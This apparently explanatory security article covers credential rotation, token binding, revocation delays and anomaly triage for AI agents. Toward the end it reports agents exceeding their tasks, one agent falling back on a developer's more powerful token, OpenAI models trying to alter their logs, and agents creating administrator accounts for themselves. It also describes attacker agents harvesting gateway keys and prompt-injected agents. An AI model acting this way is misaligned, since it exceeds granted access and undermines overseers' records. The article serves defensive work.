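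Developers can prevent most of the collisions by letting only one process refresh the token. That process takes a lock, gets the new refresh token and saves it to the shared file before doing anything else. The other processes wait, then read the file again. This doesn't help if the server's reply containing the new token is lost.

For those, some authorisation servers allow a grace period, during which a token that has just been used still works. If the server answers the repeated request with the same R2, a thief who uses the stolen token during the grace period gets a copy of the agent's refresh token, and the alarm usually goes off one refresh later. If the server issues a separate new token to each caller, the thief has an independent line of tokens and the alarm may never go off.

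If each sub-agent has its own grant, an alarm disrupts only one sub-agent, but there are more consent pages to approve. Someone still has to approve the new grant after an alarm, which is awkward if the agent works at night. An OAuth extension called CIBA lets the provider send the approval request to the user's phone. Otsuka and colleagues argue that human approval can't keep up with the number of requests agents make, but this matters less for an occasional new login.

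### Tokens that are useless without a key

RFC 9700's other option is to bind the token to a key, so a copied token is useless without that key. The two standard ways to do this are DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) and mutual TLS.

With DPoP, the agent's software generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. For each request, the software signs a short proof containing the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and the fingerprint, and rejects old or reused proofs. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a proof, and a proof copied along with it works for at most one request, of the same type and to the same address, within a short time.

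With mutual TLS, the software presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the token contains that certificate's fingerprint. The connection shows that the caller has the private key, so the caller doesn't need to sign each request. But an agent's call may pass through an orchestrator and a tool gateway before it reaches the service, and Otsuka and colleagues note that only the first system to decrypt the connection can check the agent's certificate. A draft standard would add signed proofs that travel all the way to the service, but its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026.

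Key-bound tokens prevent misuse of many of the stray copies that agents leave in transcripts, prompts and logs, as long as the private key isn't left there too. They are still far from universal. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) report in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* that Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, uses bearer tokens, and that mutual TLS is optional in another, the Agent Communication Protocol.

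### Workload identity

A private key stored in a file is another secret that can be stolen. With workload identity, the agent doesn't need a stored key because the platform it runs on confirms its identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe how this works in SPIRE, the reference implementation of the open standard SPIFFE.

The operator first registers the agent's expected properties, such as its container image and the account it runs under. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE program on the same machine, without presenting any secret. The program inspects the requesting process and, if the details match the registration, issues a short-lived certificate or signed token, which the agent can exchange for access to other systems. Cloud providers offer similar arrangements, and build systems such as GitHub's can certify that a job comes from a particular repository and branch.

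Planned rotation is then automatic, because every token is new and there is no stored key to replace. The payments company Block runs a full system of this kind in production, but most organisations are far from this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

With short-lived tokens, the weak point becomes the rule that decides who can get one. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign in October and November 2026 in which an intruder with stolen credentials for a company's code repositories created new branches there. The company's cloud trusted the build system's identity, and jobs on those branches used it to get in. They collected the secrets available to the build system and files describing the cloud infrastructure. This could have happened even if the company had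 no permanent cloud key. A rule that trusted only a protected branch, which requires a second person's approval, would have made the attack harder.

### When the intruder controls the agent's machine

An intruder who runs code on the agent's machine has far more options than one who finds a token in a log.

| Protection | Thief has only a copied token | Intruder runs code on the agent's machine |
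|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access token | Can use it until it expires | Can copy each new one |
| Refresh-token rotation | Can use a copied refresh token until the agent next refreshes | Can take access tokens and leave the refresh token alone |
| Key-bound token | Can't use it | Can sign requests with the key, and can copy the key if it is in a file |
| Workload identity | Can use an issued token until it expires, unless it is bound to a key | Can often request tokens as the agent |

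Keeping the private key in a security chip gives some protection against an intruder on the machine. The intruder can have the chip sign requests but can't copy the key, so removing the intruder from the machine ends most of their access. They could still sign proofs in advance, with later times on them, and use them from elsewhere. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random value that the service has just issued.

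If several agents share a machine, an intruder may get all of their identities. McCarthy and Ramati describe this kind of theft in the same campaign. The intruder stole a token from an application running on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The token allowed its holder to start new containers with access to the host machine's whole disk, which the intruder used to collect the service-account token of every program on that machine. One of these tokens belonged to a certificate manager that could read another tool's secrets, and those secrets gave the intruder control of the entire cluster. Short lifetimes would have helped little, because the intruder could collect new tokens as they arrived on the machine.

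### Brokers and gateways

Brokers and gateways keep the real credential off the agent's machine. Some give the agent a short-lived token for one task. Others, like the vault that Kenney and colleagues tested, add the credential to the agent's outgoing request. Otsuka and colleagues describe vaults in which the agent holds only a handle, a reference that means nothing outside the vault, so cancelling the handle revokes access.

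Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose running an agent's credential wallet as a separate process that returns only signed results, which keeps the key out of the model's context. They also recommend that the wallet give the same answer to every request it refuses, because an agent under prompt injection could otherwise try many requests and work out the wallet's rules from the refusals. They acknowledge that careless implementation could still expose credentials.

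The usual objection to a broker is that it gathers many keys in one place, and attackers have noticed this too. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported in November 2026 that attackers had run ARTEX agents against AI gateways. From October 3 to November 5, some of Amazon's decoy servers posed as services that run language models. The attackers' agents used these decoys as their own model, and so sent Amazon their instructions, tool histories and findings.

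According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), which summarises Amazon's post, the records covered "hundreds of targets". The agents looked for LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for several model providers, Dify, a tool for building AI applications, and about ten similar products. They extracted the provider keys, tested them and pooled the working ones, which they used to pay for the models that searched for more keys. They graded a lead as level 1, a working key as level 2, and a key that led to readable data or a spendable balance as level 3. They treated keys public for more than 30 days as low in value, presumably because other thieves would have used them up or their owners replaced them.

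The agents used mostly ordinary methods: LiteLLM's default master key, unfinished installations that anyone could claim, management pages without a login and a few known software flaws. This is evidence against leaving gateways open to the internet more than against using gateways at all. Amazon's evidence also comes from the attackers' side. As Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes, it contains little about what happened to the victims, so how many gateways lost keys is unclear.

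Other reports show that gateways do get compromised. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes how attackers collected secrets from a running LiteLLM gateway and copied data from its database. Microsoft's researchers think the attackers probably got in through a chain of two software flaws, in which case changing the default password wouldn't have been enough. Attackers can also tamper with the software before it is installed. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers published a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. People downloaded it about 49,000 times.

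Whether a gateway is still worth having depends on the alternative. Suppose 20 developers' laptops all contain the same three provider keys, and each laptop has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year (an invented figure). The chance that at least one laptop leaks the keys is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A gateway with the same 5% chance would be a large improvement, and only a very badly run one would be worse. A gateway on the public internet with its default master key may well be that bad, now that agents search for such gateways. If every developer has separate keys with low spending limits, the comparison is closer, because one stolen laptop exposes only a twentieth of what the gateway would.

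Workload identity lets a gateway run without stored cloud keys, but it doesn't protect the gateway from someone who takes over the machine. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes a server named "LiteLLM-Proxy" whose access to Amazon's hosted models came from a role attached to the server, so anyone who controlled the server could use the role. The intruders apparently only mined cryptocurrency.

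### Tokens that outlive their tasks

Even a 15-minute token can last much longer than the work it was issued for. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, gives the example of 100 agents whose tasks take two minutes each, with 15-minute tokens and 1,000 cycles a day. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends, so the total is:

100 agents × 1,000 cycles × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes, or about 21,700 hours a day

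Artis's example doesn't quite work as described. A thousand two-minute cycles take 2,000 minutes, but a day has only 1,440, so some cycles have to overlap and about 139 agents would be running at once on average. If 100 agents work without a break, each can complete 720 cycles in a day, and the surplus is 15,600 hours.

The total also sounds more alarming than it is, because it adds up the lifetimes of tokens that nobody has stolen. It is more useful to divide the total by 24, which shows that about 900 tokens are valid at any moment for finished work, compared with about 140 in use. Someone who breaks into a log or cache where tokens accumulate would find more than seven times as many working tokens as the agents need.

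The longer a stolen token stays valid after its task ends, the more a thief can do with it. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an Amazon test in which one attacker's agent found a decoy MCP server that offered cloud credentials. The agent tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. A thief who copies a 15-minute token at any point during a two-minute task has at least 13 minutes left, enough for all 94 actions. If the token expired when the task ended, the thief would have one minute on average, enough for about seven actions at the same speed.

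For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) planted fake cloud credentials on decoy machines and saw a thief try 17 sets of them on Amazon's model service within ten seconds of the theft. The files the thief searched for included the configuration files of Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor. No practical token lifetime would prevent a first request that soon, but binding the token to a key would.

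Artis recommends five-minute tokens, each bound to a key and limited to one task. In the original example, that lifetime alone cuts the surplus from 21,700 hours to 5,000. Revoking each token when its task ends would cut it to at most about 830 hours, since Artis's design allows up to 30 seconds for a revocation to reach every service. Artis is promoting his own design and gives no measurements from a running system, but the arithmetic holds for any broker that issues tokens per task.

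### Long tasks and the root credential

Short-lived tokens suit short tasks. A coding agent that spends eight hours moving a database to a new server needs 96 five-minute access tokens. A thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for two and a half minutes on average. But the agent also needs a credential for requesting new tokens throughout the eight hours. A thief who copies that credential at a random moment during the task can use it for four hours on average, nearly 100 times as long. Giving the access tokens an even shorter lifetime would not reduce that four-hour average.

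Artis proposes capping the number of renewals and never letting a renewal add permissions. The cap must be high enough for the task to finish, which here means at least 95 renewals. It still stops a thief from renewing for weeks, which an ordinary refresh token might allow. But the cap depends on how long developers expect the task to take, and a longer estimate gives a thief more time. Developers who have seen an agent fail in its eighth hour will be tempted to estimate generously.

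Binding renewal to a key helps against a thief who has only the token, and a broker on another machine can hold the underlying credential. With either measure, an intruder on the agent's machine can still renew the token for as long as the agent can. The operator could require a person's approval every hour or two, or only before the riskiest step, such as deleting the old database. This limits what the intruder can do unnoticed, but the agent has to wait until someone answers.

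Sub-agents complicate long tasks further. In Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal, an agent gives each sub-agent a token with narrower permissions than its own. Each token is linked to the one it came from, so revoking the first should cut off every sub-agent. This works only if services check for revoked tokens further up the chain. A service that verifies tokens offline responds faster but won't detect the revocation. Subramanian and Sengupta consider an online check worth the delay in most cases, which seems right for a task that lasts hours.

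### What current rules require

The MCP specification makes authorisation optional. For web-based servers that use it, the November 25, 2025 version builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth and its later security fixes. Clients must use PKCE. A server must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass them on to other services. Authorisation servers should issue short-lived access tokens, and they must rotate refresh tokens for software that can't store a secret securely. MCP servers that run as local programs fall outside these rules and take their credentials from the environment, which accounts for many of the static keys in configuration files.

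*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May, criticises the protocol for relying on bearer tokens without specifying how to refresh them, revoke them or prevent their reuse. It says the core specification requires none of these measures. That is slightly overstated, given the rule on refresh tokens, but the rule applies to the authorisation server, and a developer can deploy an MCP server without an authorisation server. The specification also sets no maximum lifetime for access tokens. The NSA recommends adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection to MCP messages, which would make a copied message useless after a short time.

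The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) go further in their joint guidance on agentic AI. They recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and use mutual TLS for every call to a service or another agent. Operators should also keep a registry of agents and refuse any key that isn't in it. Like the NSA's paper, the guidance is not binding.

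If a credential expires only when a job ends, an eight-hour job leaves it valid for eight hours. For long jobs, the guidance recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them and requiring a new cryptographic proof before every privileged call. It also warns against checking permissions only at startup, because an intruder who gains access later can act on an approval that is no longer valid.

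## How is a credential replaced, and when does the old one stop working?

Short-lived tokens are replaced automatically, but someone still has to replace the API keys, GitHub tokens and database passwords that most agents hold. In planned rotation, the old and new credentials both work for a while, so the agent never has to stop. In an emergency, there may be no time for this overlap. Either way, the old credential can keep working for seconds, minutes or hours after its owner revokes it.

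### Planned rotation with two keys

The usual procedure comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, where Ilac, in *How to Rotate Access Keys for IAM Users*, described it in five steps. The examples date from 2013, but AWS still offers the same controls. With a storage step and an idle check added, it runs as follows:

1. Issue a second key while the first still works. AWS shows the secret part only once, at creation.
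2. Store the new key where the agent and its scripts will read it, preferably in a vault.
3. Move every program that uses the old key to the new one, and check that each program works.
4. Confirm from the service's logs that nothing uses the old key any more.
5. Disable the old key and check the programs again.
6. Delete the old key.

Disabling and deleting both stop the old key from working, but a disabled key can be turned back on. Suppose the developer forgot a backup script that runs at 02:00. If the old key is only disabled, the script fails once, and the developer can re-enable the key with one command and fix the script later. AWS can't restore a deleted key, so the backups would stop until someone found the script and gave it the new one. Google does let users restore deleted API keys, so deletion isn't always permanent. Re-enabling the old key is safe only in planned rotation, because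 re-enabling a leaked key also restores the thief's access.

The idle check in step 4 has to cover the longest gap between uses, since a week without activity doesn't rule out a script that runs once a month. Disabling the key fairly early is therefore sensible, as is waiting to delete it until every periodic job has had time to run and fail if it still uses the key. The overlap in steps 1 to 5 also keeps leaked keys usable for longer. With a 90-day schedule and a two-week overlap, each key works for 104 days, and a key whose leak goes undetected stays usable for an average of 52 days after the leak instead of 45.

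AWS also allows only two keys per user. In an emergency, a team that hasn't deleted last quarter's key must choose one of the two to delete before it can create another.

Most of the work is in step 3. *Why Is Credential Rotation So Hard?* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a fictional but typical company that has 13 copies of a production key and knows about only one. The others include fallbacks in the code, a configuration file, an old pipeline variable and a support ticket. The technical change takes a few hours, but finding the copies, coordinating three teams and worrying about the next deployment stretch the work to three days, and the team still misses the copy in the ticket. In a second version of the story, inventory software cuts the time to hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells that software. Revoking the old key makes the missed copy in the ticket harmless, but it causes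 an outage if a script still relies on a forgotten copy.

*Service Account Credential Rotation* (McDaniel, 2026) is a checklist that includes eight questions to answer before a rotation, such as who owns the credential, which programs use it and how to roll the change back. A team that leaves these questions until an intrusion, instead of answering them in a quiet week, will mostly be guessing.

### Where agents break the procedure

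Many agents read their keys only at startup, often from environment variables, so changing the file or the vault doesn't affect an agent that is already running or any MCP servers it launched. The agent works normally until step 5 and then fails, perhaps days after the developer marked it as moved. Restarting every process during step 3 prevents this. Alternatively, the program that runs the agent can fetch the key from the vault for each call, or reread it after a refusal, but then the agent can't work when the vault is down.

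The idle check is less useful when agents share a key. If 20 agents share one and 19 have moved to its replacement, the log shows that the old key is still in use but may not show which agent is using it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that when unregistered agents use shared keys, the systems they call may receive only a generic key, which makes it impossible to attribute an action to an agent. Giving each agent its own key means 20 rotations instead of one, but a mistake in one rotation then stops only that agent, and the log shows which agents still use their old keys.

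Replacing a key is harder during a long task. If an agent is spending eight hours moving a database and its key stops working in the fifth hour, it can safely resend any refused request with the new key, because the refused request did nothing. But the last request before the cut-off may have gone through even though the reply never arrived, and repeating it could copy the same records twice.

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed specification for gateways between agents and applications, uses idempotency keys to prevent a retry from making the same change twice. The agent attaches a unique label to each intended change. If the gateway has already carried out a change with that label, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the change. The gateway files the label under the agent's registered application, not its API key, so a retry with a new key still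 matches. Rotation can still disrupt other parts of the design. An agent can ask for a preview of a risky change and then refer to that preview when requesting the change, but the specification recommends tying the reference to the credential used to request the preview. An agent that switches keys between the two steps may have to request the preview again.

When a service refuses its key, an ordinary script stops with an error, but an agent may look for another way to finish the task. McDaniel points out that agents act with whatever credentials they can reach. A refused agent on a developer's laptop could find the developer's own, more powerful token and continue with that. Zhu and colleagues have the gateway return a fixed reason code for an invalid token, which should prompt the agent to stop and request a new credential. It seems safer still for the software around the model to handle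 that code, so that the model never has to decide how to respond.

For planned rotation, the simplest method is to let long tasks finish on the old key. The developer gives new tasks the new key and disables the old one when the last task using it ends. Both keys must therefore work for at least as long as the longest task.

### Four states for an agent

An agent usually outlives its keys, so it helps to track the two separately. Surapani and colleagues, whose paper reviews 89 sources, propose a lifecycle of four states for the agent's identity. Applied to credentials, it could work like this:

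- Registered: the organisation has recorded the agent's owner, permitted tools and limits, but the agent has no working credential yet.
- Active: the agent has working credentials. Planned rotation replaces them without changing the agent's state.
- Suspended: services refuse the agent's credentials, but the operator can restore access.
- Retired: the operator has revoked the credentials for good, and the agent's record remains.

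The separate retired state exists to preserve the identity's record. If the operator deleted the identity, an investigator who found its identifier in a log six months later couldn't tell which agent it belonged to or who was responsible for that agent.

The paper's reasons to revoke go well beyond leaks and include a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool and a change of prompt or model. Rotation would be the wrong response to several of these, because the new key would have the same permissions as the old one. Surapani and colleagues also want fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool, since an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain the ability to send email without anyone deploying new code. They propose the four-state model but didn't test it in a running system.

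### Emergency rotation and the order of steps

A leaked key is dangerous for as long as the six steps take, so the usual emergency order is to cut off access first and repair the agent afterwards. The team disables the key, ends any sessions and tokens obtained with it, issues a replacement on a machine it trusts, restarts the agent and checks that the old key fails.

Vendors disagree about whether to revoke the old credential before or after replacing it. HashiCorp, which makes a widely used vault, lists the tasks as assess, revoke, rotate, and says exposed secrets should be revoked immediately. GitGuardian's article in The Hacker News advises "Revoke last, never first", because a security engineer can usually see that a key is live but not what will fail without it. The article recommends issuing a replacement, putting it in the vault, switching every program over, deploying, monitoring,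 and only then revoking the original.

The gap is narrower than the slogans suggest. HashiCorp's list also begins with assessing the impact, and GitGuardian elsewhere tells a developer who is the only user of a secret to go straight to rotating it. The remaining dispute is whether a team should leave a leaked key working while it prepares the replacement.

When the old credential should stop working depends mostly on whether a thief is likely to use it before the replacement is ready. GitGuardian, while promoting a button that revokes a secret in under ten seconds, said attackers try an exposed AWS credential in under 17 minutes on average, and in nine at the fastest. If a developer pushes a key to a public repository, an alert may arrive within five minutes, but replacing the key everywhere could take an hour. A thief who first tries the key at minute 17 could then use it before the replacement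 is ready, unless the old key is revoked first.

| Minute | Revoke first | Revoke last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The key becomes public | The key becomes public |
| 5 | The team disables the key and the agent stops | The team issues a second key and the agent keeps working |
| 17 | The thief's first attempt fails | The thief's first attempt succeeds |
| 65 | The new key is in place and the agent resumes | The new key is in place |
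| 75 | | After ten minutes of monitoring, the team disables the old key |
| Outcome | 60 minutes of downtime, no access for the thief | No downtime, 58 minutes of access for the thief |

Revoking the key before replacing it is clearly right here, because 58 minutes is plenty of time to copy everything the key can reach, and an hour without a coding agent is only a nuisance. Revoking first would also be right for most keys that protect customer data, even if the outage were expensive.

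Revoking the old key last is better if it leaked into a ticket that five colleagues can read, because misuse within the hour is unlikely and cutting off a payment system would do more harm than the leak. Revoking last is also better if the replacement is fast. A team that can replace the key everywhere in two minutes would finish at minute 7, ten minutes before the thief's first attempt, with no downtime. The order hardly matters at that speed, so this case is a better argument for automating replacement than for either order.

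GitGuardian's rule works worst in McDaniel's own example, where a developer has pushed a key that unlocks customer records to a public repository. If the team waited to revoke that key until its three-day replacement was finished, a thief could have three days to use it. "Never first" is too strong for a key that strangers can already see, but it is reasonable advice for the large backlog of old leaks that nobody seems to have exploited.

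Some services allow a compromise between the two orders. If the agent always runs from the same servers, the owner can restrict the old key to those servers' network addresses, which shuts out a thief elsewhere while the agent keeps working. The owner can also reduce the key's permissions to those the agent needs that day. Neither measure helps against an intruder on the agent's own machine, and neither is quick unless someone has prepared it in advance.

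### Why a revoked credential can keep working

The timeline assumes that a disabled key stops at once. Whether it does depends on how the service checks credentials.

If a service looks up each credential in a central record, revocation takes effect at the first lookup after the record changes. Many access tokens are self-contained instead. The issuer writes the user, the permissions and the expiry time into the token and signs it, and any service with the issuer's public key can check it without contacting anyone. This is fast and keeps working if the issuer is down. But revoking a token at the issuer doesn't change its signature or expiry time, so a service that checks only those will accept the token until it expires.

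This is why access tokens may remain valid after a refresh token is revoked. In the mailbox theft described earlier, the thief's access token could keep working for 40 minutes after the reuse alarm.

Cloud sessions can last much longer. AWS temporary credentials are valid for 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Once issued, they don't depend on the original key, and the security company Netskope warns that an intruder can keep using them after the owner revokes that key. If a thief uses a stolen key at 09:05 to start a 12-hour session and the team disables the key at 09:30, the session could continue until 21:05.

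Temporary AWS credentials remain valid until they expire, but the owner can make them useless sooner by removing all their permissions, because AWS checks permissions at every request. AWS's guides therefore seem to contradict each other on whether anyone can end a session early. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* describes the credentials as impossible to revoke, while the guide on disabling permissions describes how to revoke them.

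AWS's console has a button that ends a role's existing sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button attaches a rule denying everything to sessions that began before a cut-off time. The cut-off is set about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the rule is still spreading through AWS's systems. Anyone who takes on the role after the cut-off gets a working session, so a team must block the credential the thief uses to start sessions before ending the existing ones.

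The rule also stops every legitimate user of the role, including any agents that share it, and AWS warns that they may lose unsaved work. AWS can instead deny a single session if the owner can identify it. An organisation can label a session with a source identity, which names the person or program behind it. This label can't be changed afterwards, and it carries over if the session is used to take on another role. An ordinary session name can change when the role does, so a rule that relies on the name may miss the thief. Permissions attached directly to a resource, such as a storage bucket, may need a separate denial.

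### How long the delay lasts

Even a central lookup takes time to reflect a change, because large providers keep copies of their records on many servers and update them one after another. Engineers call this eventual consistency. Several people outside the providers have measured the delay.

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports the most careful test, done for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between almost 8 and almost 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

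Leon then ran five trials that sent requests from the United States, Europe and Singapore at the same time. Over the whole period, the median success rate was about 49% from the United States and Europe and 22% from Singapore. Leon couldn't explain the difference from outside, since a request from Singapore doesn't necessarily go to a server there.

Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* puts the delay at AWS at about four seconds but doesn't give the number of trials. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a personal blog post, repeated that test and tried other clouds with a script that checked roughly once a second.

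| Change | Time until the service enforced it | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key deleted | 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 | Leon |
| Newer type of Gemini API key deleted | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Google service account key deleted | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Google service account disabled | About 5 seconds | Kabinet |
| AWS credentials or permissions changed | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae |
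| Microsoft Entra user disabled | 9 and 14 seconds in two runs | Kabinet |

Only the first row rests on a stated number of repeated trials, and the others are closer to spot checks. Even the first row's figure may be too low, because Leon limited the request rate out of consideration for Google, which a thief wouldn't do. Providers' own documents allow for longer delays. AWS warns that policy changes may take a few minutes, and Microsoft mentions up to 15 minutes.

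Google first closed Leon's report as something it wouldn't fix, then reopened it on May 22, 2026 as a highest-priority bug. The delay before the old credential stops working seems avoidable, since Google's service account keys stop working in seconds on infrastructure of the same size.

A thief with an automated agent can do a lot in 16 minutes. In Amazon's decoy test, the attacker's agent took 94 actions in less than 13 minutes. In the revoke-first timeline above, a Google API key deleted at minute 5 would typically have kept partly working until minute 21, so the thief's first attempt at minute 17 might have succeeded. The delay also undermines keys made for a single task. If a broker creates a Google API key for two minutes of work and then deletes it, the key may stay usable for another 23 minutes, longer than the 15-minute tokens that Artis criticised.

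A four-second delay matters less for copying data but can still matter for containment, because Agavriloae showed that an intruder with enough rights could undo a block at AWS before it took effect. AWS has fixed one variant, in which deleted keys could still create new ones. For the other variants, Agavriloae recommends first denying access through an organisation-wide policy, which an intruder in one account can't change, and then deleting keys and ending sessions. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* describes the same kind of policy for cutting off a session in progress.

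### Ways to shorten the delay

Software can revoke a token it no longer needs by sending it to the authorisation server's OAuth revocation endpoint, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised as RFC 7009 in 2013. The server must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. When it revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant if it can. The endpoint is easy to use, but it changes only the issuer's records, so a service that checks signatures offline will still accept a revoked token.

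It also requires the caller to have the token. If a thief has already exchanged the agent's refresh token for a new one, the developer doesn't have the new one. The developer then has to withdraw the whole grant on the provider's settings page, unless reuse detection has already ended it.

Token introspection (RFC 7662, from 2015) catches revoked tokens that an offline check would miss. The service sends each token it receives to the issuer, which replies whether the token is still active. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, apart from any delay between the issuer's own servers. Each check adds a network call. If a call takes 30 milliseconds, a task with 2,000 checks takes a minute longer, which hardly matters to an agent that spends far more time waiting for its model. Dependence on the issuer is a more serious drawback. If the issuer goes down, every service must either refuse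 all agents or accept tokens it can't check. Services often cache replies to reduce both problems, but a service that caches them for five minutes may accept a revoked token for that long.

Zhu and colleagues recommend opaque tokens for agents, meaning random strings that a server has to look up. They require revocation to take effect immediately everywhere, and recommend an emergency switch that blocks all of an application's keys at once. Immediate revocation is easier in their design than at Google because all requests pass through one gateway. These measures cover only credentials that the gateway issued, so a thief who has the underlying database password can bypass them.

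With the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, the issuer notifies services of changes, so they don't have to keep checking whether a credential is still valid, and ordinary requests don't slow down. The framework defines how one organisation sends signed security messages to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages for events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. If the developer's company disables an account, its identity provider can notify GitHub, the cloud provider and the mail service, and each can end the matching sessions within seconds.

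This adds complexity, because both sides must support the standard and set up a connection, and the receiver has to match the account in the message to its own sessions. Matching is awkward for agents that work under a person's name, because a message about that person may stop the agent too, or miss a sub-agent with its own token. A lost message leaves the session open, so short expiry times are still needed as a backstop. Surapani and colleagues list the speed at which revocation reaches partner organisations as an unsolved problem in agent identity.

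Microsoft's cloud has its own form of continuous access evaluation, which ended the sessions in Kabinet's test. Restoring access was also delayed. After Kabinet re-enabled the account, Microsoft kept refusing it for some time, even after a new sign-in. A team that disables an account by mistake may therefore need longer to restore access than it took to remove it.

### Testing that the old credential fails

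A provider's confirmation message doesn't prove that the old credential has stopped working. Google's console showed Leon a message that a deleted key could no longer be used, while the key still worked. Under RFC 7009, the server also reports success when it receives a token it doesn't recognise, so a developer who pastes the wrong string gets the same reply as one who revoked the right token.

The only direct way to test whether an old credential has stopped working is to use it. Before a planned revocation, the developer picks a harmless request, such as reading the account's name, and checks that it works with the old credential. After the revocation, the developer repeats the request with both credentials. It should fail with the old one and succeed with the new one, which rules out an outage as the cause of the failure.

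While a change is still spreading across a provider's servers, a single refusal is weak evidence that the old key has stopped working everywhere. If 5% of the servers still accept the key and requests reach them at random, 20 requests in a row will all be refused 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It takes about 90 consecutive refusals to bring that below 1%. Sending 90 requests takes less than half a minute at four a second, but requests from one place may keep reaching the same servers. Leon's regional results are a reason to test from at least two regions and to continue for several minutes after the last success. For Google API keys, Leon advises allowing 30 minutes and watching the key's usage in the console during that time.

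The reason for the refusal matters too. A rate-limit error doesn't show that the old key no longer works. After AWS denies a session, the test should return a permission error, because AWS still recognizes the credentials. The developer also needs to test any access token or cloud session obtained with the old key before the revocation, if a copy is available.

A test can give a misleading result if the tool uses a different credential from the one the developer intends. AWS's command-line program caches temporary credentials until they expire, so after a revocation it may keep using the old ones when the developer means to test the new ones. Clearing the cache and naming the credential explicitly avoids this. The developer also has to keep a copy of the old secret in the vault, out of the agent's reach, until the test is over.

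Logs can supplement the test, since they may show other people trying the old key. They help less at Google, which groups requests made with any deleted key under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN". An entry there might come from a thief trying the leaked key, or from a forgotten script still using another key that was deleted last year.

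## When does anomalous agent behaviour call for immediate rotation?

An anomaly calls for immediate rotation when someone other than the agent may have its credential. If the agent itself is misbehaving, its owner should suspend it first, because it would use a new key just as it used the old one. It is often unclear from the logs which has happened.

Suppose GitHub's log shows that the example agent's token downloaded 40 private repositories at 03:00, although the agent normally works in one. There are four likely explanations:

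- A thief is using a copy of the token.
- A malicious issue misled the agent through prompt injection.
- The agent exceeded its task unprompted. The developer asked it to fix a bug, and it searched every repository it could reach for similar code.
- Nothing is wrong. A colleague has added a nightly backup that uses the same token, or a new version of the model searches more widely.

### Telling the four causes apart

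| | Stolen credential | Misled agent | Agent exceeding its task | Harmless change or fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of requests | Often an unfamiliar address | The agent's usual address | The agent's usual address | The usual address, or a new one that a colleague can explain |
| Matching agent run | None | Yes, after the agent read outside text | Yes, with no such text | Yes, or a recorded change to the software |
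| Tools | Often a program the agent doesn't use | The agent's own, for a new purpose | The agent's own, sometimes in unplanned ways | The usual ones, used more or less often |
| New credentials | Common | Possible | Possible | Only if someone planned them |
| First response | Revoke and replace | Suspend, then remove the text | Suspend, then narrow the permissions | Fix the fault or adjust the alarm |

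The most informative check is to compare GitHub's log with the agent's own record of its tool calls. If GitHub received 40 download requests and the agent's record contains none of them, someone else is using the token. The comparison works best if each agent has its own credential. At OpenAI, many research runs shared one credential for fetching software packages, so the credential alone couldn't show which run had made a request. Workload identity is more precise. Otsuka and colleagues explain that it identifies a particular running copy of an agent on a particular machine, though it doesn't guarantee what that copy will do next.

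The agent must not be able to edit the record. OpenAI found that models in its tests sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, although none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors used.

A request's source address is weaker evidence. Malware on the developer's laptop sends requests from the expected address, and an agent running in the cloud may have a new address every day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that worked from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", which would leave few stable addresses to recognise.

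Unfamiliar requests and new credentials both suggest that someone has stolen an agent's token, but the agent itself may be responsible. On July 19, 2026, an alert at OpenAI reported unusual requests concerning identities and permissions. The company's own agents had made them, and had also created administrator accounts for themselves. Whoever is responsible, replacing the original token won't be enough if there is a new credential.

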